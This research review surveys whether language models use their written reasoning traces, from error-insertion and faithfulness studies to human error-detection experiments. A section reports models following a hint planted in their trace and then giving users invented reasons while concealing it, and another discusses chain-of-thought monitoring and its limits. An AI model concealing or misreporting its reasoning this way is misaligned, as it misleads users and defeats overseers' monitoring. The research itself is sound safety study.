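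The second experiment gave the models reasons to expect mistakes. In one condition, the team replaced ten characters in the earlier text at random but left the numbers unchanged. Claude's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 70% to 99%, and nearly all the recoveries involved no visible repair. The typos contained no information about the right number, but they may have led the model to check the trace more closely, which would raise d, or to rely on it less and work from the question, which would lower u. Either change could produce the same increase in recoveries, so the recovery rate alone can't distinguish between them.

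In another condition, the prompt told the model to watch for mistakes and fix them. Llama still recovered in about 42% of GSM8K cases, but the share with a visible repair rose from 1% to 4%. Claude's recovery rate rose from 70% to 77%, and its share with a visible repair rose from 3% to 16%. The instruction had more effect on whether these two models showed their repairs than on whether they made them. A low rate of explicit correction may therefore partly reflect how a model tends to write.

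The third experiment, on GPT-4 only, varied where the mistake appeared. A copying error changes a number that already appears in the question or the earlier trace. A calculation error changes a newly calculated value. A propagated calculation error changes the new value and its next appearance, but leaves the text in between unchanged. On GSM8K, GPT-4 still answered correctly in 95% of cases with copying errors, 79% with calculation errors and 26% with propagated calculation errors.

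The failure rate rose from 21% to 74% when the trace contained a second copy of the wrong value. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-4 needed only a fifth of its calculated values. But the two conditions didn't involve all the same values, and a value that a trace repeats is probably one that later steps need, so some of the increase may come from a higher u.

A model can use an error and correct it in the same continuation. In one example, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha, for a total of $400. The team changed Samantha's $125 to $123 in two places. GPT-4 used the wrong figure to calculate Daisy's amount as $173, then silently corrected Samantha's amount to $125 when adding up the total, and got $398. Scoring only the final answer would count this as a failure and miss the correction.

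### Two mechanisms or one

Yee and colleagues conclude that visible and invisible repairs come from distinct mechanisms. Their argument comes from neuropsychology, where researchers use the effects of brain damage to infer how the mind is organised. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* explains the standard form, called double dissociation. If damage to one brain area impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second area does the reverse, the two areas are probably somewhat independent. In the usual example, damage to Broca's area impairs speaking, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding language.

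Yee and colleagues treat changes to the trace as the damage and the two kinds of recovery as the functions. If a change affects the two kinds differently, they count this as evidence for separate mechanisms. They found such differences in most of their comparisons, but the direction varied between models. When mistakes were larger, GPT-4 made more visible repairs and fewer invisible ones, Claude made slightly fewer visible repairs and many more invisible ones, and Llama made more of both. Typos also shifted GPT-4 towards visible repairs and Claude towards invisible ones. In Llama, the effect of typos on the two kinds did not differ significantly (p = 0.07).

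Llama's results don't fit the paper's summary that whatever raised one kind of recovery lowered the other. Where the two do move in opposite directions, arithmetic may explain part of it. GPT-4 recovered from every large mistake on MultiArith, 96% of the time with a visible repair, which left only 4% for recoveries without one.

A single mechanism could also produce these patterns if the model didn't always write down what it caught. On GSM8K, GPT-4's recovery rate rose from 79% to 98% when the mistakes were larger, and the share of those recoveries with a visible repair rose from 64% to 83%. Perhaps GPT-4 catches glaring mistakes more often and is also more likely to comment on them. Llama's recovery rate on GSM8K more than doubled, but the share with a visible repair stayed at 8% to 9%, though it rose on the other three datasets.

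Neuropsychologists disagree about how much a double dissociation proves. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that a double dissociation can arise in a distributed network with no separable components, which is a serious problem when studying a neural network. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater argues that double dissociation can't be a general method for discovering separate modules. He adds that even a single dissociation can rule out theories that can't reproduce it.

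The results are still valuable when used in that more modest way. The theory that models recover only by ignoring the trace can't explain the effect of the mistake's size. It is still unclear whether the recoveries come from one mechanism or two.

### Interrupting reasoning models

Reasoning models have far more room to catch mistakes, since their traces are long and often include checks. Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open ones, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 mathematics problems that all nine had solved. They repeated the tests on 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. They interrupted each trace after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, in one of seven ways:

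- adding a correct step written by another model
- paraphrasing the whole trace up to that point
- inserting random characters into the last step
- replacing the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- adding a wrong step
- adding an invented mathematical fact
- replacing the last step with the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic

Each model then continued its own trace eight times. The team called a model majority-robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

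Majority robustness was close to 100% in most conditions. Early interruptions did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model did worst throughout. In a test with interruptions at 30%, the smallest model was majority-robust on 65% of problems, compared with 94% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 99% for QwQ-32B. Repeated mistakes also had little effect on the larger models. After five wrong steps on the logic problems, separated by paragraphs of the model's own reasoning, QwQ-32B answered 99% correctly, while the smallest model's accuracy fell from 63% after one wrong step to 46% after five.

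These rates of error propagation are very low, so they leave u almost undetermined. The choice of problems makes low use more plausible, because if a model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve a problem, one with 32 billion can probably solve it again from the question, especially with most of the trace still to write. Timing is ambiguous too, because late in a trace the model may already have worked out and checked the answer, so one bad step would change little even if the model didn't catch it.

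Yang and colleagues tested several of the same models, but they started the trace with a whole passage of bad reasoning instead of altering one step. Accuracy dropped sharply when the passage was about an unrelated question or worked through the right question to a wrong answer. Larger models were worse than smaller ones at abandoning a short, irrelevant opening. So these models do build on text in their traces when they fail to reject it.

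Von Recum and colleagues object that this setup resembles an attack, because none of the opening is the model's own reasoning. The objection is fair as a point about how often models will meet such text in practice, but it matters less for whether a model can depend on its trace. The two sets of results are compatible if the models usually catch a single bad step but not a long bad opening.

### Doubt

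After an interruption, the models often wrote "wait" or something similar. In one problem, they had to find a two-digit number for which putting a 5 in front gives 12 less than nine times the number. When the team inserted a paragraph about slavery and the US Constitution, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote that this had nothing to do with a two-digit number and went back to the problem. When the team inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, the model wrote an objection and returned to the question. It also wrote "wait" after a correct step from another model, then concluded that the step was right.

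Von Recum and colleagues had a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after an interruption expressed doubt. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped after an interruption, most of all after irrelevant or misleading text, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Traces that went on to reach the right answer had a slightly higher share of sentences expressing doubt.

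Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The paraphrased text expressed doubt in fewer sentences (about 7%), and the models continued in the same confident style (about 8%). A manual check of 100 paraphrases found that they kept the meaning, but paraphrasing still lowered accuracy more consistently than any other interruption, including the inserted mistakes. Seven of nine models also wrote much less afterward. The team concludes that doubt is a central part of recovery. But a paraphrase changes the style, length and amount of doubt together, so the experiment can't show which of them matters.

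Adding the word "Wait" after an interruption is a more direct test. On the logic problems, this raised majority robustness by about 1 percentage point or less after a wrong step or an invented fact. Most models already recovered from these, so there was little room for improvement. The gain was 20.5 points after unrelated reasoning inserted 10% of the way through. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models follow irrelevant openings. Their own cue, "But wait, let me think again", helped considerably after incorrect reasoning, though accuracy stayed far below what the models achieved from scratch.

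A model can express doubt without having found a mistake. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had four smaller non-reasoning models state their confidence after each step of a mathematics problem. At steps where a model had made a mistake of its own, Theron set the stated confidence to 10% in some runs and 95% in others. Low confidence raised the rate of correction by 3.7 to 22.5 points, depending on the model. At steps that were already correct, it cut the share of right answers by up to 22.8 points. Doubt in the trace evidently makes a model reconsider, whether or not anything is wrong. These results are also fairly direct evidence that models use what is written in the trace.

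### Longer traces as evidence of reading

Models also wrote more after most interruptions. A longer trace might show that the model noticed the inserted text even if it never mentioned a mistake, much as psychologists treat a pause after an error as a sign that a person detected it. Von Recum and colleagues compared the length of each trace with the original, leaving out the inserted text:

| Model | Correct step added | Wrong step added | Wikipedia paragraph |
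|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +14% | +32% | +665% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0% | +9% | +124% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +5% | +20% | +57% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | +9% | +18% | +158% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1% | +10% | +54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | +404% | +390% | +625% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +5% | +14% | +159% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | +6% | +9% | +53% |
| QwQ-32B | +8% | +16% | +167% |

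Added length alone doesn't show that a model is repairing a mistake. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much as before even after a correct step, when there was no mistake to repair. Including this model raises the average increase after a correct step from 6% to 50%. The Wikipedia paragraph is also a poor test, because it replaces a step of the original trace, and the model may have to write that step again whether or not it processed the text about the Constitution.

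The comparison between a wrong step and a correct one is more convincing, because both look like ordinary mathematics and both come from another model. Every model except Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote more after the wrong step, by 3 to 18 percentage points. This is good evidence that the content of the step affected what came next, at least in some runs, because a model that ignored the step would not be expected to write more after a wrong one.

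Longer text after a wrong step is weaker evidence that the answer depended on the step. A model may spend two paragraphs rejecting a claim it didn't need. The averages also combine runs that recovered with runs that didn't, and a model that builds on a mistake may write more because its results stop making sense. A better test would take only the silent recoveries and compare how much the model wrote after the wrong step with how much it writes when the step is correct.

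A trace of normal length doesn't show that the model ignored the mistake, because a model can correct a mistake without adding any text. For example, it might follow 3 × 12 = 46 with 36 − 6 = 30.

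## The view that a trace can shape the answer without describing how it was reached

People who disagree about recoveries can still agree about error propagation. If the line 3 × 12 = 46 leads a model to answer 8, it seems clear that the model used its trace. On a third view, this shows little more than that the text influenced the answer.

An answer of 8 is not evidence that the model multiplied 3 by 12, that it did so because it needed the total, or that nothing important happened outside the text. Readers of the lines about the pens will usually assume all three.

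*State over Tokens* (2025) uses the distinction between a log and a state in computing to explain how a trace can shape the answer without describing how it was reached. A log records what a program has done, while a state holds what the program needs to continue. Different computations can lead to the same state, so we can't tell from the state which one took place. But changing the state can change what the program does next. If a trace is a state, we should expect mistakes inserted into it to carry through to the answer, even if the trace doesn't record how the model worked at all.

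### Four requirements for an explanation

The fullest argument against reading traces as explanations comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies the causally important factors behind an output and correctly describes how these fit together. They break this down into four requirements:

- **Causal relevance:** changing a step changes the conclusion. If someone can replace a statement with its negation and get the same answer, the statement is irrelevant.
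- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion comes from the stated steps and not from something else. Suppose a model is adding the sides of a triangle, 5 + 12 + 13, and the prompt contains a false hint that the sum is 32. If the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, the stated steps aren't the reason for the answer.
- **Completeness:** the trace discloses every critical cause of the conclusion, though not every operation inside the network.
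- **Soundness:** the steps meet the standards of correct reasoning, such as logic.

Inserting a mistake mainly tests causal relevance. If the pens trace leads to 8, the answer depended at least partly on the altered line. That is little evidence of completeness, because other factors may also have contributed. The trace is also unsound, since 3 × 12 isn't 46. A trace could therefore determine the answer completely and still not be faithful by this definition.

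A person who miscalculates 3 × 12 as 46 and writes it down has given an accurate account of bad reasoning, which a soundness requirement would exclude. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly. But they also call their four requirements, including soundness, jointly necessary. These claims seem incompatible, and their argument is stronger without the soundness requirement.

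They count silent recovery as a failure of relevance, completeness and soundness. In their example, a model calculates the third side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides without comment. Anyone following the text would get a perimeter of 33, but the model gets 30. The 16 doesn't affect the answer, nothing in the text accounts for the 13, and the two lines contradict each other.

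The claim that the trace is incomplete is the most convincing, because the 13 must have come from somewhere outside it. The claim that the trace is irrelevant is weaker if the model registered the 16 and replaced it, as Llama seems to have done with some of the larger mistakes in Yee and colleagues' experiments.

Barez and colleagues add that silent recovery doesn't necessarily violate causal dependence, since even a wrong step may help the model reach its conclusion. The line with the 16, for example, may have prompted the model to look for the third side. The version they released in July 2025 did not require dependence separately. With this addition, their position is compatible with the view that a model can correct a mistake and still use its trace.

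In the triangle example, the model made the mistake itself. When an experimenter inserts the mistake instead, the false line can hardly count as the model misreporting its own reasoning, but anything the model leaves out afterward is still its own omission.

The practical worry is that people rely on traces as explanations anyway. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. It classified 21.7% as basing a method or a safety argument on the assumption that traces reflect a model's internal computation. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40%.

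### Traces from the wrong problem

Researchers can rarely check every line of a trace automatically. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, got around this by using iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems and records which quantities each step should use. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and facts about their organs, then asks how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 21 + 18 = 16.

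The team trained small models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters, on problems needing up to 15 operations. The models differed only in the traces they were trained on. Some saw correct traces. Others saw each problem and its right answer with a trace from an unrelated problem, so they learned to write about the wrong quantities before answering. For another group, the team randomly shuffled the tokens in the traces' opening sentences.

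This table gives the share of right answers:

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 99% | 83% | 58% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 100% | 99% | 84% | 60% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 99% | 75% | 44% | 28% |
| From unrelated problems | 82% | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| No trace | 88% | 25% | 18% | 18% |

The models with unrelated traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they answered 82% of familiar problems correctly. Short problems account for most of this accuracy. The models solved almost every problem of up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven. On problems longer than any in training, they did about as well as always answering 0, which would be right about 15% of the time.

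The last row is the most important comparison. A model that wrote no trace scored 88%, compared with 82% for unrelated traces, so the unrelated traces didn't help and may have lowered the score. Text that looks like reasoning can therefore accompany a right answer without contributing to it. This supports the suspicion that some traces have no influence on the answer, more than it supports the claim that a trace can shape an answer without describing how it was reached.

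The scrambled traces are better evidence for that claim. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% with no trace. Writing the trace clearly helped, although none of these traces passed the check. But the traces were not meaningless, even though they were invalid as derivations, because the later sentences were still readable and the scrambled text contained the right names and numbers. The comparison is also between models with different training, so it shows that this kind of trace is useful but not which parts of a particular trace the model used.

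Even the model that had seen only correct traces sometimes reached the right answer with an invalid trace. These traces accounted for 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23, but not all of them count as silent recoveries. Of the 750 at 23 operations, the checker couldn't parse 352, and another 377 had a step that used the wrong quantity. In 234 of those 377, the wrong quantity or its result happened to have the right value, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. In both situations, the model could have followed its text exactly and still been right, as with 3 × 12 = 37 in the pens problem.

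Training can also produce features that readers take as signs of planning. Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on iGSM calculate only the quantities they need, and took this as evidence that the models work out in advance which quantities are necessary. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, needed or not. On problems with 15 operations, only 40% of this model's traces were free of unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on concise traces, so the concise style came largely from the training examples.

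Puduppully and colleagues keep their conclusion narrow. They don't claim that written reasoning is unimportant, a claim that the first row of the table would contradict. They point out that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the network, and that they didn't measure whether any trace was faithful. They also warn against applying results from such small models directly to the most advanced ones.

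### What models say about text that changed their answers

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, first measured how text in a trace influenced the answer, then asked the models about that influence. They wrote 50 requests for lists, each with one item that almost always appears, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted into the model's trace a hint to leave that item out. The stated reason was hatred of humans in the extreme hints and something milder in the plausible ones, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name.

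Three reasoning models answered each request 100 times without a hint, 100 times with an extreme hint and 100 times with a plausible one, for a total of 45,000 answers. After the hinted answers, the team asked why the model hadn't mentioned the missing item. They counted a reply as acknowledging the hint only if it gave the hint's reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Item listed: no hint | Extreme hint | Plausible hint | Hint acknowledged: extreme | Plausible |
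|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

When the question stayed the same, adding a hint to the trace lowered how often the models listed the item by 56 to 93 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the trace influenced the answer. However, the hint was an instruction to leave something out, and following an instruction is not quite the same as building on an intermediate result like 46.

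The two columns on acknowledgment show what the models said about an earlier answer when someone asked. The trace itself plainly stated why Einstein was omitted, so these columns aren't evidence that it misdescribed anything. Only the later explanation was misleading. Ericsson and Simon argue that people's explanations of their own thinking are also less reliable than what they say while they think.

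Two features of the experiment probably lowered the acknowledgment rates. In the paper's sample conversations, the model is told that its thinking is private and that the user can't see it, which may encourage concealment. The team also reports 30,000 follow-up replies, one for every hinted answer, apparently including answers that still contained the item and so had no omission to explain. This would lower the rate most for DeepSeek-R1, which kept the item in 44% of its answers after a plausible hint.

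The explanations were often inventive. In one sample, DeepSeek-R1 told the user that Einstein's major work came too early in the century. In the new trace before that reply, it had written that it couldn't reveal its bias and needed a rational explanation, so the trace described the concealment even though the reply didn't.

The model's explanation also depended on where the hint was. When Hao and colleagues put a similar hint about Abraham Lincoln in the user's message, DeepSeek-R1 openly stated that it had left him out at the user's request. When the hint was in the trace, the model treated it as its own decision but gave the user a different reason for leaving Lincoln out. Typists, too, sometimes treat a computer's actions as their own, taking the blame for errors it has inserted.

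### What readers infer from a trace

Even if a trace contains everything that influenced the answer, readers may not be able to tell which parts mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this on traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school word problems. They deleted one sentence from a trace, kept everything else up to a chosen later sentence, and had the model write that sentence again. The model always picked its most probable next token, so chance couldn't alter the result. If the new sentence had a different meaning, they concluded that it depended on the deleted one.

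Levy and colleagues then showed 80 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, the trace and four earlier sentences, only one of which had this effect. The participants had to pick that sentence, and they could see what the model wrote when it was missing. Each person answered 50 questions. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

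One of the questions suggests why the task was so difficult. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to consider what it should find first. Another option, which restates the problem and includes the 60 metres, seems the obvious choice. Deleting it had no such effect, presumably because the model could still read the figure in the question.

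A reader who chose the restatement would have been right about where the 60 metres is stated, but not about which sentence led the model to mention it next. The test also doesn't show that the filler sentence affected the final answer, since it may only have changed the order in which the model wrote things. Participants scored 21% on the Qwen3-32B questions, which is below chance. Perhaps they tended to choose sentences with a clear logical link, and the model could most easily get the content of those sentences from somewhere else.

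The finding concerns what readers infer from a trace's description of the reasoning. It can't show that traces lack influence, because every question included a sentence whose deletion changed the text. The study also doesn't compare traces with reasoning written by people, so we don't know whether readers would be any better at predicting the effect of deleting a line from a colleague's notes.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) used language models as the readers and measured how each step affected the final answer. They had a model continue its trace 50 times from the end of each step and recorded how often it reached its original answer. They counted a step as important if it changed that rate by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, two steps both suggested that there might be an error somewhere. The first made no difference, while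 the second raised the rate from about 52% to about 94%.

For Qwen3-1.7B without its reasoning mode, only 1.8% of steps in the main test set were important. Du and colleagues scored other models that had been trained to identify these steps from the text. On the scale they used, chance is about 0.02, and measurement noise limits even a perfect model to roughly 0.5 or 0.6. The trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.07 to 0.10 on traces that ended in a right one. Part of the difference may be that the error in a wrong trace is often in the line that states the answer, where it is easy to spot.

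These results are more persuasive than the test on people, because Du and colleagues used steps the model had written itself and measured their effect on the answer. But their measure gives a low score to any step the model was certain to write. If a model always multiplies 3 by 12 correctly, the line 3 × 12 = 36 doesn't change the probability of answering 6, though changing the 36 to 46 might. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a step can be logically necessary and still count as unimportant by their measure.

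*ReasoningFlow* (2026) compares the logical relations suggested by a trace's language with how hiding one step affects the wording of another. On competition problems that QwQ-32B had worked through, the measured effects predicted the apparent relations no better than choosing the nearest steps did. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants said they struggled to connect premises to conclusions when a trace branched or revised itself. A trace may therefore state a correction without making clear to a reader what the correction affected.

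### Influence without a full account

One reply is that a text can be a working part of a computation without fully describing it, like the figures people jot down during a calculation. Barez and colleagues partly agree. They call a trace "causal" if its steps measurably affect the answer, and they think such a trace offers partial transparency even if it isn't faithful. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much a reader may conclude from the trace.

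They also reject the argument that faithfulness is too strict a standard because people rationalise too. They answer that we can often check people's reasons against documents and other evidence, that training can lead a model to keep its real objectives out of its text, and that researchers can inspect a model's internal activity in a way that would be unacceptable with people. These are good reasons to demand more of models, but they don't show that people's written reasoning is more faithful than models'.

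A second reply comes from people who want to monitor models for dangerous behaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call monitoring a model's written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. A monitor needs only some sign of a harmful plan, not a complete account of the computation. A model that can't carry out a difficult plan without writing parts of it down is likely to give such a sign. For this purpose, the trace's influence on the answer matters more than how fully it describes the computation. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, a monitor reading the traces would have found the hint that the models later concealed.

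Puduppully and colleagues object that a trace can be necessary without being correct, so a monitor may read a trace the model needs and still see the wrong derivation. This is a bigger problem for someone checking a proof than for someone looking for signs of bad intent, which may be visible even in a faulty derivation. Korbak and colleagues' argument also depends on how developers train models. As Puduppully and colleagues summarise it, traces are informative because training has made them useful for reaching the answer and hasn't rewarded them for looking a certain way.

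Monitoring is less reliable when the trace has little influence on the answer. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B, this time with its reasoning mode on, to judge whether the narrator of an anecdote was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of its traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of its verdict. When the question included a cue suggesting that the narrator was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time, and only 15% of its traces contained such a step. In most of the others, the verdict was largely settled before the reasoning began, so even a step that mentioned the cue, the likely cause of the verdict, had little effect on it.

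## What people do with their own slips and with planted errors

People can help test these views because their use of written working is often fairly clear. Hardly anyone can state a standard deviation to two decimal places without calculating it, so someone who gets it right on paper has almost certainly used the figures on the page. A low rate of error propagation in a model would be good evidence that the model wasn't using its trace if such people carried nearly every error through to the answer, but it is much weaker evidence if they catch many of their errors.

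### Errors people find in their own work

In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, Allwood and Montgomery (1982) studied 20 people. Ten thought aloud while they solved two statistics problems, and the other ten had to check each step after finishing it. The participants made 56 errors and detected 25 of them.

About half of the detected errors were computational. People most often noticed that something was wrong because a calculation gave an extreme value. A mean higher than every score in the data, for example, can't be right. They discovered some errors spontaneously, and others because they disliked something about the solution besides its numerical value. Only people who were told to check found errors by repeating a calculation. The instructions to check led people to remove nine errors, although they tended to follow them mechanically.

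Allwood (1984), in *Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving*, looked more closely at which errors escape. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, summarises the results. Students thinking aloud made 327 errors, and how many they caught depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Kind of error | Share of all errors | Caught by the student | Share of errors left at the end |
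|---|---|---|---|
| Execution, such as a wrong calculation | about 60% | 83% | 29% |
| Solution method or higher-level mathematics | about 25% | 48% (method), 25% (higher-level) | 40% |
| Skipped step | 9% | 0% | 29% |

These figures imply that the students caught about two thirds of their errors overall. How often an error survived is a poor measure of how far they relied on their working, because the rate was 17% for calculations and 100% for skipped steps, with the same students and the same problems. It makes little sense to say that they hardly relied on their calculations but relied completely on the steps they left out.

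Allwood also classified what people were doing when they found errors. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, describe four kinds of episode:

- **Affirmative evaluation:** the person compares a result with what they already know about the answer.
- **Standard check:** the person looks over the work without suspecting anything in particular.
- **Direct error hypothesis:** the person sees a strange result and immediately thinks of an error that could explain it.
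- **Error suspicion:** the person is puzzled by a result or a procedure but can't explain what is wrong.

These descriptions of behaviour don't establish which mental processes produce it. But in every case the person is examining a result or the steps that led to it, so catching the error is itself a way of using the working. This may also be why nobody caught a skipped step, which leaves no line on the page to examine.

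### Slips and mistaken methods

Psychologists use the word "slip" more narrowly than most people do. The psychologist James Reason defines a slip as an error in carrying out a sound plan, and a "mistake" as a plan that was wrong to begin with. Someone who means to make coffee and absent-mindedly makes tea has made a slip. In the pens problem, writing 46 when working out 3 × 12 would be a slip. Adding the 6 pens that were given away, instead of subtracting them, would be a mistake in Reason's sense. "Mistaken method" is a clearer name for that kind of error here, because the mistakes that experimenters insert into traces are often just wrong numbers.

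The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason as saying that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and "can pass unnoticed for long periods". The usual explanation, given by Blavier and colleagues, is that a slip conflicts with what the person intended, so they may notice it from the action alone, as typists sometimes feel that they have hit a wrong key without looking at the screen. When the method itself is mistaken, the person does what they intended, so they can detect the error only from the outcome, and only if they have some idea of what the outcome should be.

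In the pen problem, the mistaken method gives 8.4 pens each, and the fraction might make someone stop and think. With 6 people instead of 5, the same method would give 7 each, which wouldn't look wrong.

*Detection of Everyday Errors*, a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes, describes the same two routes to detection, through the action and through its outcome. It adds a third, in which something physically stops the person from continuing, as when the wrong key won't turn. This seldom happens in written arithmetic, where a person can write 46 instead of 36 and carry on.

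Conflict with an intention can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same difference appears when people check work that isn't theirs. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, gave students spreadsheets that earlier students had built from a word problem. The inspectors had no intentions of their own for the cells to conflict with, yet they found 69% of the execution errors and 48% of the planning errors. The more likely reason is that a typing error leaves something visible in the spreadsheet, while a wrong plan may not. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 16 execution errors. Blavier and colleagues also mention a study with the opposite pattern, in which observers noticed other people's mistakes more easily than their slips.

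People miss many errors even when they are looking for them. According to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), people are 95% to 99% accurate when they enter spreadsheet cells, but the participants in nine inspection experiments, over 1,000 in total, found only about 60% of the errors on average.

Many of the mistakes inserted in experiments on models, including those of Gao and of Yee and colleagues, are altered numbers. They resemble the execution errors that Allwood's students caught 83% of the time. If a model uses its trace as those students used their written work, it should recover from most altered numbers and have more trouble with a mistaken method.

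### A calculator that gives wrong results

An experimenter who waits for people to make errors cannot control where the errors occur or how large they are. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, planted errors by programming an on-screen calculator to show wrong results. They gave students six problems to solve with the calculator, telling them that they were helping to test a tutoring program. The calculator worked properly except on the third and fifth problems.

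The third problem was 1,994 − 1,942, and the fifth was 6,766 ÷ 12. In Study 1, the calculator added 15% to both results, so the students saw 60 instead of 52 and 648 instead of 563.83. Some students got the bare calculations. Others got them as word problems, one about the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942 and the other about the cost of tuition. For some students, the calculator also waited four seconds before showing each result, which might give them time to estimate it.

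The team measured suspicion in three ways:

- **Reporting:** at the end, the student mentioned doubts about the calculator in a box for feedback.
- **Overriding:** the student ran the calculation, saw the wrong result and entered the right answer anyway.
- **Rechecking:** the student typed the same calculation at least twice.

Students counted as suspicious on a problem if they overrode the calculator's answer or rechecked it. Rechecking a wrong answer always gave the same result, so a suspicious student could still end up with a wrong answer. Half of the 240 students had a calculator that worked properly throughout. Almost none of this group rechecked, which makes rechecking a good sign of suspicion. In the same group, 97.5% got the subtraction right.

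With the faulty calculator, only 20 of the 94 students who ran the subtraction showed suspicion, as did only 8 of the 109 who ran the division. The rest ran the calculation once and didn't give the right answer. Most of them presumably copied the calculator's result, as nearly everyone did on the earlier problems.

An error of 15% may be too small to notice. Small errors are hard to spot even for people looking for them. In *Knowing Right From Wrong In Mental Arithmetic Judgments*, Rinne and Mazzocco (2014) asked children aged about 10 to 14 to judge quickly whether sums were right or wrong. Half of the sums were wrong. The children were correct on 90% of the easy items but only 62% of the hard ones, which had larger numbers or near misses such as 13 × 4 = 47.

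For Study 2, LaCour and colleagues raised the error to 120%, which made the grandmother 114 years old, because errors of 30%, 60% and 90% had little effect in pilot tests. They also added two results that broke a basic rule of arithmetic: −9 × −7 came out negative, and 0.5 × 0.9 came out as 3.45. Study 3 was the same except that students who did well could win a gift card. The table shows how many of the students who used the calculator on each problem became suspicious, and how many of all those with the faulty calculator reported it.

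| | Study 1 (15% too high) | Study 2 (120% too high) | Study 3 (120%, with prize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | not included | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | not included | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| Reported at the end | 4 of 120 (3%) | 47 of 120 (39%) | 54 of 122 (44%) |

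Whether a problem was worded as a story mattered more than the size of the error. In Study 2, the story versions of the two original problems raised the odds of suspicion about eightfold. Study 2 also seems to show that people catch large errors more often than small ones, as the models did in Yee and colleagues' experiments. But when LaCour and colleagues combined the three studies, that increase came from students who saw the stories, and larger errors had no significant effect among those who saw bare numbers. A result of 114 apparently looks acceptable as the difference between two four-digit numbers, but not as the age of a woman born in 1942.

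This fits the explanation of why mistaken methods go unnoticed. People need an expectation to compare an outcome with before they can catch an error from it, and the story gave them one. But only two problems had both versions, and an effect that isn't statistically significant may still exist, so the result doesn't show that size makes no difference.

The prize seems to have made students try harder, since those in Study 3 scored higher on a separate numeracy test, but it didn't significantly increase suspicion. Carelessness therefore doesn't explain very well why so many students accepted the wrong results.

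### Equal use, different rates

More numerate students were more likely to become suspicious in all three calculator studies, but they were no less likely to use the calculator. So two groups could use it equally often and still let different numbers of errors through. An experimenter who measured use by the rate of error propagation might wrongly conclude that the numerate students used the calculator less.

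Students who became suspicious on the subtraction problem kept using the calculator on later problems as much as the other students did. Catching an error evidently didn't mean they had stopped relying on the calculator or had never needed it.

In the formula u(1 − d), numeracy seems to raise the detection rate d while leaving the rate of use u about the same. This isn't quite proof, because LaCour and colleagues counted someone as using the calculator if they typed in the whole problem and pressed the equals key. A numerate student might do that and also work out the answer mentally.

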